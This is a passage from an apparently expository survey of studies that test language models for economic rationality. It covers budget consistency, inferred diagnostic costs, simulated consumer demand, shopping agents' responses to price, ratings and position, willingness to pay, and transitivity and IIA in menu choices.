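Echenique and Saito's axiom generalizes this reasoning. It applies to any list of payoff pairs, each with the larger payoff first (here 60 > 56 and 46 > 35), in which every state and every purchase appears equally often on each side. The beliefs and budgets then cancel, and the product of the corresponding price ratios must not exceed 1. In the example, the product is (0.60/0.40) × (0.60/0.40) = 2.25.

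To turn this into a score, Andrews counts a pair only if the larger payoff, multiplied by a factor e, still exceeds the smaller one. The violation disappears once 60e is at most 56, so the score is 56/60, or 0.933, and the penalty is 0.067. In 2026, he knew of no such test on a language model.

Andrews would also describe each problem in several ways and count contradictions between the model's answers as violations. That would have exposed GPT-3.5's weakness with reworded prices. His penalties can't prevent trivial solutions. A model could bring the budget penalty to zero by always splitting its money equally, and the probability penalty to zero by calling all basic outcomes equally likely. This resembles the choice networks that avoided wrong signs by not responding to cost, so anyone who trains with these penalties should also check that the model still responds to prices and evidence.

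### Recovering the costs behind a diagnosis

Budget tests show whether some objective could explain a model's choices, but they usually don't show whether anyone would want that objective. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the objective itself in four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of disease. Separately, they asked it to diagnose disease, diagnose no disease, or defer the decision.

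The two answers together can be used to infer how much weight the model gives each kind of mistake. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed disease a loss of 4 and deferring a loss of 0.5. If the probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing disease, 4p for diagnosing no disease and 0.5 for deferring. The best policy is to diagnose no disease when p is below 12.5 percent, diagnose disease when it is above 50 percent, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues inferred the losses from the choices by fitting a logit, which identifies the ratios between the losses but not their absolute size.

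They then checked how often a model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and a set of costs. The columns use different costs or prompts:

| | Costs the model says it uses | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
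| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models described their own priorities badly, and often exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed disease than a false alarm. The fitted costs had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. A model can also score high in the middle column without weighing risks carefully. Some models almost always deferred, and a very low cost of deferring is enough to explain that. Comparing the scores with those of random or constant choosers would help, as it does for GARP.

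The most surprising result is in the last column, where Yamin and colleagues added the probability that the model had itself stated in a separate conversation. This gave the model no new evidence about the patient, yet it became more decisive, as if deferring had become less desirable. Supplying the true probability had a similar effect. A prompt meant to change only the model's beliefs therefore also changed its apparent preferences, which a one-attribute test tries to avoid.

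Asking models to use particular costs worked only partly. The fitted cost ratios usually moved toward the requested ones, but many stopped short or overshot, and some moved the wrong way (12.5 percent of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning). The method was still useful for forecasting. The improvement that Yamin and colleagues predicted from correcting a model's costs correlated with the observed improvement at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs fitted after the new instructions, but they had fitted those costs to the same decisions whose results they were predicting.

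### Objections to using rationality as a standard

A model can make coherent choices and still weigh errors badly. If a diagnostic model treated a missed disease as a tenth as bad as a false alarm, it would diagnose disease only when the probability was above 91 percent, yet it could pass every test in this section. Andrews agrees that coherence is not enough. Estimating how heavily the model weighs each error, as Yamin and colleagues do, would reveal the problem, but somebody still has to decide which weights are acceptable.

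Another objection is that expected utility may be too strict. People reasonably value a dollar more in some circumstances than in others, and a cautious system might prefer known risks to unknown ones. Andrews answers that economists have developed tests for weaker theories that allow both. The ticket buyer's choices above would still be contradictory even if money could have a different value in rain than in dry weather. But weaker theories allow more behavior, so passing their tests is weaker evidence.

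Andrews cites Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2025), who dispute that rational choice theory is a suitable foundation for language models. A model can play many characters, and there is no obvious reason why its answers as a cautious doctor should agree with its answers as a gambler. Andrews's proposal partly allows for this by fixing one role for each set of questions and requiring consistency only within it. He also doesn't need to assume that the model really has preferences. If a shopping agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, a trader can exploit this to take its user's money, whether or not the agent has preferences.

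## Changing the price in a prompt: simulated consumers and shopping agents

A tester can name a product and a price and ask a language model whether it would buy, instead of giving it a budget to divide. Some researchers do this to forecast what people would buy, and others to find out how a model will spend its user's money.

The forecasting idea became popular in 2023. The economist John Horton proposed treating language models as simulated economic agents. The political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues built "silicon samples", invented respondents whose demographics and political beliefs match those of a national sample. James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe applied the idea to market research. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) describe the demand curves this early work got from GPT-3 as broadly downward-sloping but generally not monotone.

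Later demand curves had similar faults. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) simulated 1,000 diaper purchases at each of several Pampers prices, with the rival brand Huggies held at 30 cents. When Pampers cost less than 30 cents, the simulated shoppers almost always bought them. Above 30 cents, Pampers' share fell overall but rose slightly at 35 and 40 cents.

### What else changes when the price changes

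Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that changing only the price in a prompt may also change other things about the simulated shopper. A human respondent has an income, a shopping history and a local store before the experiment begins, and randomizing the price can't change them. For a simulated shopper, the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, and it may do so differently at each price.

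To check this, they took 40 grocery and household products from Walmart's website and priced each at eleven levels, from zero to twice the regular price. They then asked GPT-4o mini to fill in blanks about the situation. When the product's price was higher, the model gave higher figures for a competing product's price, the price the shopper had paid last time, and the number of days until the product expired.

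These guesses are reasonable. In real stores, a high price often does mean that similar products are expensive too. But they can ruin a price test, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each extra dollar on a product lowers a shopper's utility by 0.5, and each extra dollar on the rival product raises it by 0.4. If the model imagines the rival's price rising by 90 cents for every dollar, the measured effect per dollar is

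−0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.14.

If it also imagines a fresher product, worth another 0.2 per dollar, the total becomes +0.06 and demand appears to rise with price.

Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether it would buy each product, 50 times at each price, and put the same question to about 1,000 Americans. People's demand fell as the price rose, but the model's average demand rose at first and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

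*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) reran the design on GPT-4o and examined the model's written reasoning. At a price of zero, the reasoning often cited a likely pricing error, and the model declined to buy. When the prompt established the context first, the reasoning treated the product as free, and the demand curve sloped downward. The suspected pricing error explains the low demand at zero but not the rest of the inverted U that Gui and Toubia found.

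Their theoretical argument is that the prompt is ambiguous. "The product is priced at $6. Would you buy it?" could be asking for either of two probabilities:

P(buy | do(price = 6)) or P(buy | price = 6).

The first question is what happens when an experimenter sets the price to $6, and the second is what happens in stores where the price happens to be $6. The right answers differ, so no model can answer both questions correctly from the same prompt. But a forecaster needs only the first answer. A future model could learn to assume that people who ask about a price usually mean the first question, and the ambiguity would then do forecasters little harm.

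### The remedies and what they cost

A partial remedy is to specify more in the prompt. Gui and Toubia gave the model 500 invented shoppers per product, each with details such as age, income and occupation. This improved the demand curves but didn't fully correct them.

Next, they fixed the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola at $8.26, Coke's regular price. The simulated shoppers now bought Coke if it cost $8.26 or less and never if it cost more. Real demand falls more gradually as the price rises, because some shoppers prefer Coke and others never look at the other price. Stating the competing price kept the model from inferring it, but also gave it far too much weight in the decision. The diaper experiment, which also stated a competing product's price, had a milder version of the same problem.

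Adding more personal detail eventually made forecasts worse too. Gui and Toubia used data on real people to compare predicted and actual purchase probabilities for each product and price. The average error was 0.225 with 14 demographic facts and fell to 0.097 when they added a score for how readily each person spends money. It then rose to 0.193 as they added 15 more traits, such as numeracy and personality.

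The remedy they favor is to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explains that the researchers draw the price at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know this. Across GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, it reduced the error by between 1 and more than 60 percent. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the human answers for some types of product and tested it on others:

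| Average error in purchase probability | Ordinary prompt | Prompt explaining the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned on the survey | 0.134 | 0.113 |
| Fine-tuned on the survey and unrelated Amazon purchases | 0.233 | 0.120 |

(The fine-tuned models saw the same type of prompt in training and testing.)

Without fine-tuning, the ordinary prompt did worse than always forecasting 50 percent, which can never be off by more than 50 percentage points. The explanation helped, but the forecasts were still off by 40 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning helped much more, but it requires the human survey that the simulation was supposed to replace.

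It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from explaining the experiment, because the revised prompt changes the model's role too. The ordinary prompt says "You, AI, are a customer", while the revised one calls the model an expert in predicting customer behavior. A third prompt that kept the expert role but left out the explanation would separate the two changes. The revised prompt suits only forecasting, because a shopping agent has to make the purchase itself and real sellers don't set their prices at random.

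The wording around a price can matter as much as the missing details. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) simulated buyers with eight language models, using prompts that announced discounts and gave the original price. When the researchers removed these cues and left only the final price, about 54 percent of the price elasticity remained, so nearly half of the apparent response to price was a response to the discount cues.

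### Shopping agents on a page of eight products

An agent on a shopping site has to guess less because it can see the competing products and their prices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* studies this setting in a simulator called ACES. The agent receives a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and is told to choose something suitable for a typical person.

The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. In each version they shuffled the positions, multiplied each price by a random factor, changed the ratings and review counts, and assigned tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. They then fitted a logit to each model's choices:

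| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of price | −1.62 | −1.61 | −2.19 |
| One extra star of rating | 4.91 | 8.30 | 5.39 |
| Top row instead of bottom | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| First column instead of fourth | −0.30 | 1.12 | −0.26 |
| Second column instead of fourth | 0.56 | 0.02 | −0.74 |
| Third column instead of fourth | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.16 |

If a product has a 10 percent chance of being selected, raising its price by 10 percent lowers that chance to 8.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and to 8.3 percent for Gemini. Adding a tenth of a star to its rating has a much larger effect, raising the chance from 10 percent to 15.4 percent for Claude, 20.3 percent for GPT-4.1 and 16.0 percent for Gemini.

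Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient lets us express its effect as a price increase. If a feature adds b to utility, it offsets multiplying the price by e^(b/|β|), where β is the coefficient on the logarithm of price. For Claude, an extra tenth of a star adds 0.491, and e^(0.491/1.62) is about 1.35, so the seller could charge 35 percent more without losing sales. The equivalent increase is 67 percent for GPT-4.1 and 28 percent for Gemini. Moving to the top row is worth a price increase of 113 percent for Claude, 91 percent for GPT-4.1 and 17 percent for Gemini, although the row carries no information about the product.

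The researchers describe the agents' price elasticities, roughly −1.6 to −2.2, as broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers. They had no human participants, and the size of the human response is disputed. The agents' elasticities are close to the estimate from ordinary grocery sales in the first section (−1.97), but about five or six times the estimate from random prices (−0.34). The settings also differ, since an agent that must buy one of eight similar products can switch more easily than a shopper who came in for a particular brand.

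These estimates can change quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row.

### Do agents look at ratings first?

Cherep and colleagues compared agents with people directly. Thirty participants each made 50 choices between the same pairs of products that the 17 models saw, and the models completed more than 80,000 trials in all. The table gives the number of percentage points by which being higher rated or cheaper raised a product's chance of selection, for some of the models:

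| | Higher rated | Cheaper | Cheaper, with equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.6 | 34.3 | 51.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested |

The 93.2 points for Llama 4 Maverick and the 9.4 for people come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. People saw only the original pairs, whose ratings could differ. On those pairs, 13 of the 17 models responded significantly to price, by 15 to 34 points, or roughly two to four times as much as people. That ratio is uncertain because neither human figure in the table differs significantly from zero. Several models responded to ratings more than ten times as strongly as people did.

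Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents compare ratings first and consider price only if the ratings don't decide the choice. Three results support this interpretation. For most models, price mattered far more when the ratings were equal. When the researchers made the prices equal as well, persuasive messages such as "This product is a best seller!" had their largest effects, reaching 53 points for GPT-5. Finally, once one product was clearly cheaper, cutting its price further made agents only slightly more likely to choose it.

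The first result doesn't require a hierarchy, though. An agent that simply adds up the attributes in a logit can produce a similar pattern. Suppose the higher rating shifts the utility difference by 4 in a product's favor and the lower rating shifts it by 4 the other way, while a lower or higher price shifts it by 2 in the same manner. If the product has the higher rating, being cheaper rather than more expensive raises its probability of being chosen from σ(2) to σ(6), or from 88 to 99.8 percent. The gain is only 12 points because the product was already likely to be chosen. If the ratings are equal, the same price change raises the probability from σ(−2) to σ(2), a gain of 76 points. The agent weighs price the same way in both cases, yet its results look much like o3's. The same reasoning applies to the larger effect of persuasive messages when ratings and prices are equal.

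The weak effect of larger price differences is better evidence for a simple rule, but those pairs had similar ratings, so a small price difference may have been enough to decide most choices. A smaller test with three products also counts against a strict hierarchy, because being the cheapest raised selection by 42 to 57 points even though the researchers had not equalized the ratings. Some groups may have contained ties, however. A more decisive test would keep raising the price of a product with a slightly better rating. An agent that adds up advantages would eventually switch to the other product, while one that always puts ratings first never would.

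### Willingness to pay

The logit also shows how much money a model would give up for a feature, its willingness to pay, by the same calculation as the commuter's value of time. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave models 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel, and compared the results with a 2015 study of human guests by Lorenzo Masiero and colleagues:

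| Willingness to pay, HK$ per night | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models undervalued the view and overvalued the club, compared with people. One reason is that the prompt described the club at length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails. When the researchers cut that description, Llama's valuation of the club fell to HK$864. Adding a passage about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled Gemini's valuation of the view and more than quadrupled the other two models' valuations. A hotel could therefore raise what an agent will pay by writing more about a room.

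The calculation becomes unreliable when price barely affects a model's choices, because it divides by the price coefficient, which is then close to zero. Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip paid for by the company. Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for the club rose to HK$92,562 a night, although no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200. When they also added three past choices of the more expensive room, Gemini's price coefficient turned positive. Neither result is a believable valuation, and the model had probably just learned to pick the expensive room.

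*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) applied the same method to 28 models, using 3,600 choices among 179 real New York hotels. Five small models nearly always took the first hotel listed, and two others hardly responded to price. The other 21 all preferred lower prices, with coefficients on the logarithm of price ranging from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. If two otherwise identical rooms cost $200 and $300, these coefficients imply that GPT-5.4 would choose the cheaper one about 95 percent of the time and Qwen3 30B-A3B only 54 percent.

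A model can also prefer lower prices overall but respond wrongly within part of the price range. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, preferred rooms in the second-cheapest tenth of the price range to otherwise identical rooms in the cheapest tenth. Kireyev suggests that it treated very low prices as a sign of poor quality.

As in the commuter example, a model that chooses more consistently has larger coefficients on every attribute, whatever its trade-offs. A large price coefficient therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives price more weight relative to other attributes. More capable models tended to choose more consistently, but capability didn't predict how they traded price against quality. At a nightly rate of $250, GPT-5.4's choices implied that an extra point of guest review score, out of ten, was worth $107. The figures for the smaller Mini and Nano versions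 were $222 and $500.

Kireyev puts most human estimates between zero and about $60 for the same point, while estimates for the 20 models he could measure well ranged from $68 to $1,071. No people did his tasks, and the human figures come from studies with very different methods. The dollar amounts also depend on the prompt. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering lowered its figure from $1,020 to $147. But the ranking of the models changed much less than the amounts, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than comparisons with people.

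Buecheler and colleagues measured the value of a sales claim without fitting a logit. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a claim to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth a price premium of 12.9 percent. A neutral sentence was worth 2 percent, although at equal prices GPT-4o chose the product with the added sentence nearly every time in both cases. For Claude Sonnet, the best-seller claim was worth 1.8 percent, while Amazon's Nova Micro still preferred the product with the claim at more than double the price. That doesn't necessarily mean the claim itself had more influence on Nova Micro, because any claim will look valuable if a model barely responds to price. With no claim on either product, Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical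 items 44 percent of the time when the difference was 10 percent, compared with 1 percent for Claude Sonnet.

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their results confirm that large models usually respond to price in the right direction, but models from the same family differ so much that a developer using a later model would need to measure its response to price separately.

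### When the response is much larger than a person's

Whether an exaggerated response is sensible depends on what the model is used for. For a model that stands in for consumers, it is an error. A retailer who relied on the simulated Coca-Cola shoppers would expect to lose every customer by charging one cent more than the competitor. That forecast is useless for setting a price, even though it correctly predicts that a higher price loses customers.

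A large response does not violate internal consistency, because a logit with very large coefficients is as consistent as one with small ones. If two products are identical except for the price, even a 100-point response is correct, because nobody has a reason to pay more. Small human responses are also a poor model of rationality, since they can reflect inattention or differences in taste that cancel out when researchers average over a group. For example, thirty people may each have firm but different reasons for choosing between two pairs of headphones, while a single language model's choices reflect the same tastes every time.

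When an agent shops for someone, it matters whether a large response to price comes from choosing the better option more consistently or from making a different trade-off between price and other attributes. Consistency is usually good, because a user who wants the better deal gains nothing from an agent that misses it a third of the time, as a distracted person might. But an agent that consistently pays $500 for a review point its user values at $20 still wastes money. On identical hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393, and neither average is right for every traveler.

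Telling the agent about the user helps, but agents can overreact. Cherep and colleagues found that a sentence such as "The user is on a tight budget" made price dominate so much that other features hardly counted, rather than just giving price somewhat more weight. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student traveling as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro always took the cheaper room. That may have been sensible, because rooms with different prices were at least HK$400 (about $52) apart, and a student could reasonably refuse to pay that for a view. Testing whether the agent had stopped weighing price against other features would require offering the view for HK$10.

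## Menu tests of language models: dominance, transitivity and irrelevant options

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether a model's preference between two options stays the same when researchers swap the options' positions or add an option that nobody should want. They use small menus, much like the ones psychologists have given to people. Price tests, by contrast, measure only how strongly a model responds to one attribute.

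In the most detailed of these tests, Buchanan and Foster had twelve language models choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected yearly return between 2 and 18 percent and a standard deviation, the usual measure of risk, between 10 and 55 percent. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason first. Seven have public weights, and the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, run only on their developers' servers. None was among the strongest models of mid-2026.

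### Reading utilities from logits

Because a language model picks each word with a softmax, a model at temperature τ chooses as if each label i had the utility

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ,

where uᵢ is the label's raw score, also called its logit, and εᵢ is standard Gumbel noise. An economist studying commuters has to estimate u from their choices, but anyone with access to an open model can read it directly. If the logits for A and B are 4.1 and 3.0, the odds at temperature 1 are e^1.1, or 3 to 1. For the closed models, Buchanan and Foster mostly repeated each question 20 to 50 times and used the frequencies.

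The equation holds for any softmax, so it can't show that the logits reflect preferences about portfolios. A model that simply liked the letter A would have "utilities" too. To separate the two, the researchers present each menu twice, swapping which portfolio carries which label. If Δu is the logit of A minus the logit of B in the first layout, and Δu′ is the same difference after the swap, the corrected preference is

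Δz = ½(Δu − Δu′).

Suppose a model scores the safer portfolio 0.6 higher than the riskier one, but also adds 0.9 to whichever is labeled A. A's score minus B's is then 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 when the safer portfolio is A, and −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3 when the riskier one is. Half the gap between these results, (1.5 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, recovers the preference for the safer portfolio. The method assumes that the bias is equally large in both layouts. It also can't separate a bias toward the letter A from a bias toward the first position, because A always comes first.

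### The six indices

| Index | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The probability that the answer is one of the labels on the menu |
| Reflexivity | How evenly the model divides its choices between two identical portfolios |
| Monotonicity | The share of pairs in which the model favors a portfolio with a higher return and less risk |
| Transitivity | The share of triples in which preferring a to b and b to c goes with preferring a to c |
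| Continuity | Whether gradually improving a portfolio, from worse than a fixed one to better, takes the model through indifference |
| IIA | How little the odds between two portfolios change when a third, worse than both, joins the menu |

Buchanan and Foster's "monotonicity" test is a test of dominance, since it compares pairs instead of following the output as an attribute changes step by step. It also assumes that risk is bad, so someone who enjoys risk could fail it and still be consistent.

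The reflexivity and IIA scores both equal 2/(1 + r). For reflexivity, r is the odds in favor of the preferred label when the two portfolios are identical. For IIA, r is the factor by which adding the third portfolio changes the odds between the other two, so an IIA score of 1 means no change and a score of 0.5 means the odds changed threefold.

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The last column below converts each IIA score into a change in odds. These values are approximate because the scores are averages.

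| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2 times |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 1.4 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.6 times |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 2.1 times |
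| GPT-4o Mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 2.4 times |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3.0 times |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 3.0 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 5.1 times |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 5.2 times |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 5.6 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15 times |

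The paper's discussion gives the lowest transitivity score as 0.957, but its table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Some of Haiku's cycles could be due to chance, since its probabilities came from 25 answers per comparison. Even 0.857 is far above the 0.5 expected from random preferences. The index counts only triples in which one option is preferred to a second and the second to a third, and random preferences would then favor the first over the third half the time.

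### How serious are the IIA failures?

A threefold change in odds matters most when two options are close. Suppose a model favors portfolio A over B by 9 to 1. If adding a third portfolio cuts those odds to 3 to 1, A's share of the choices between the two falls from 90 to 75 percent, and A remains the favorite. If A started at 60 percent, the same change would cut its share to 33 percent and make B the favorite. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but that the strength of their preferences is not.

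The index can be misleading as a ranking of models, because it depends on how sharply each model's choices follow its utilities. The researchers fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is a portfolio's expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. The log of the odds between two portfolios is then κ times the difference in V. The scale κ ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4.

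A fifteenfold change in odds is a change of about 2.7 in log odds. Dividing by Gemma 4's κ gives 1.8 units of V, which is worth roughly two percentage points of expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, the change in log odds is only 0.16, but dividing by its small κ gives 4.2 units. So Llama's valuations shifted more in economic terms than Gemma's, even though Llama had the best IIA score and Gemma the worst. Llama's choices are so close to random that the shift barely changes the odds.

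Buchanan and Foster also suggest that position bias and IIA failures have a common source because, they say, models with low reflexivity tend to have low IIA scores. Their table gives little support for this, since the correlation across the twelve models is only about 0.24 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has one of the better IIA scores despite a reflexivity of 0.000.

The index doesn't show which of the two original options gains. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a preregistered test that measured this in a model called Jev, using classification questions with one correct answer. Every type of added option changed the odds between the original options. An option resembling the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which raised the odds of the correct one by about 10 percent. The attraction effect found in people would have lowered them.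 Adding a clone of an existing option changed Jev's top choice in 15 percent of the questions from one dataset, and in 31 percent of the closely contested ones.

Jev's behavior resembles that of riders splitting between red and blue buses, and it can be sensible, because two labels that mean nearly the same thing should share their probability. The portfolio results are harder to justify, since the added portfolio was worse than both of the others and gave no reason to reconsider either.

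### When position decides the choice

Most of the twelve models had a reflexivity score near zero, meaning that they almost always chose the same label when the two portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster are right that this has no economic consequence, because the user gets the same portfolio either way. But their appendix contradicts their claim that the bias appears only when the portfolios are identical.

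The appendix reports how often one of the seven open models picked the same label in both layouts, which means position decided the outcome. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio dominated the other. It happened in 14 percent of comparisons where one portfolio offered more return for more risk, and in 42 percent of those where the two had equal utility according to the fitted function. For Llama 3.1 70B, the equal-utility figure was 59 percent.

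Reflexivity scores are a poor guide to how often position determines a model's choices. Gemma 4 had the worst score of the open models, yet position determined only 4 percent of its choices between risk and return. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best score, the figure was 14 percent.

The bias can matter to users even though it mostly decides cases in which the model assigns the options nearly equal value. Two portfolios that Qwen 3 8B rates equally may differ greatly in value to someone close to retirement. The bias also doesn't average out across users. If thousands of people ask about the same two funds in the same order, the fund in the favored position gains customers merely because of its position, as products in the top row did in the shopping experiments.

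When the researchers let four models explain their reasoning before answering, position bias grew relative to κ in all four. Dividing the bias by κ expresses it in units of V, or very roughly in percentage points of return. Measured this way, it rose from 4.5 to 14.4 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 3 8B it also changed direction.

### Measuring and installing a risk attitude

All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. For example, suppose one portfolio has a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another has 8 and 20 percent. At Qwen 3 8B's β of 0.0031, the first has a utility of 4.6 and the second 6.6, so Qwen should prefer the riskier one. At Ministral's β of 0.0114, the utilities are 3.6 and 2.7, so Ministral should prefer the safer one. But these preferences are weak. Given each model's κ, Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio about 65 percent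 of the time, and Ministral would choose the safer one about 52 percent of the time.

These risk attitudes depend on how the question is presented. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the same information in a compact table, its β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, or almost no risk aversion. The finding that models dislike risk by default seems fairly solid, but a model's exact β applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

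Buchanan and Foster then tried to give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen risk attitude. For a target β, they calculated the utility difference between two portfolios and adjusted the model's weights to bring its logit difference close to κ times that amount. They also penalized the model for favoring a label or changing its odds when a dominated portfolio appeared.

| | Original model | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
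|---|---|---|---|
| Measured β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| IIA | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

The researchers write that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals. By their own standard errors, both lie just outside, but the differences are too small to matter to an investor. The extra penalties were important, since earlier versions trained mainly to match the utility function had IIA scores of only 0.355 and 0.587.

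The evaluation used new menus, but they were portfolio menus of the same kind as those in training. It is an open question whether a model trained this way would also become more cautious about insurance or a nonrefundable hotel room. An owner who wants a particular attitude to risk would have to test for it in the setting where the model will work.

### Transitivity under stricter tests

A model can satisfy transitivity fairly easily when each option has only two numbers, because any fixed formula that combines them into a single score will do so. Tversky's gambles are a harder test, since he designed them to produce cycles. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave these gambles and two newer sets to ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They varied how the prompt displayed the odds and prizes, and collected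 60,000 choices.

They tested weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, in which the chooser switches among consistent rankings. Only 11 of their tests gave substantial evidence of a violation, and all 11 were in models tuned for chat or instructions. The students saw the chance of winning as part of a disc, but the models received it as a number, which makes a small difference harder to overlook.

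Another limitation is that Song and colleagues combined the answers from both presentation orders. A model that always chose the first gamble would appear to choose each gamble exactly half the time, and would pass both tests without comparing the gambles. This may help explain why the untuned models never failed.

The result is less favorable under a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a beats b with probability 0.9 and b beats c with probability 0.6, then a must beat c with probability at least 0.9. A probability of 0.7 would satisfy the weak version but not the strong one. Every model with fixed utilities and independent, identically distributed noise, including the logit, meets the strong condition.

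In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Even with the wording and order held fixed, every model violated the strong condition on every task by more than chance would explain. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

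Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings and switches between them from answer to answer. Mixtures of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had effectively only one ranking, so it can't explain the violations there. Having several preferences is also an odd explanation for inconsistent answers to factual questions, such as which city is larger. Some of that inconsistency probably comes from gaps in the models' knowledge.

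### Moral choices

Wasson and colleagues test such mixtures more directly in their study of moral judgments. Each question described two wrongs, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a former general saying he would never buy an American product, and asked which was worse. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's first output, with reasoning turned off. The five models each answered six blocks of questions, in two orders, giving the 60 sets of probabilities mentioned earlier.

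Of these, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and 13 fit a mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues also tried a stricter condition, that the model follow one ranking at least 90 percent of the time in every comparison. Only 8 sets met it, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

Thirty-six out of 60 is well above chance. Seven moral principles give 21 comparisons, and settling each by coin toss would produce a consistent ranking only 0.24 percent of the time. The mixture result is harder to interpret, because a very small inconsistency is enough to fail. If a model chooses a over b and b over c with probability 0.99 each, and a over c with probability 0.97, the triangle sum is 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.03 = 2.01. This exceeds the limit of 2, although the model follows one ranking almost perfectly. A count of passes and failures doesn't distinguish such cases from serious inconsistencies.

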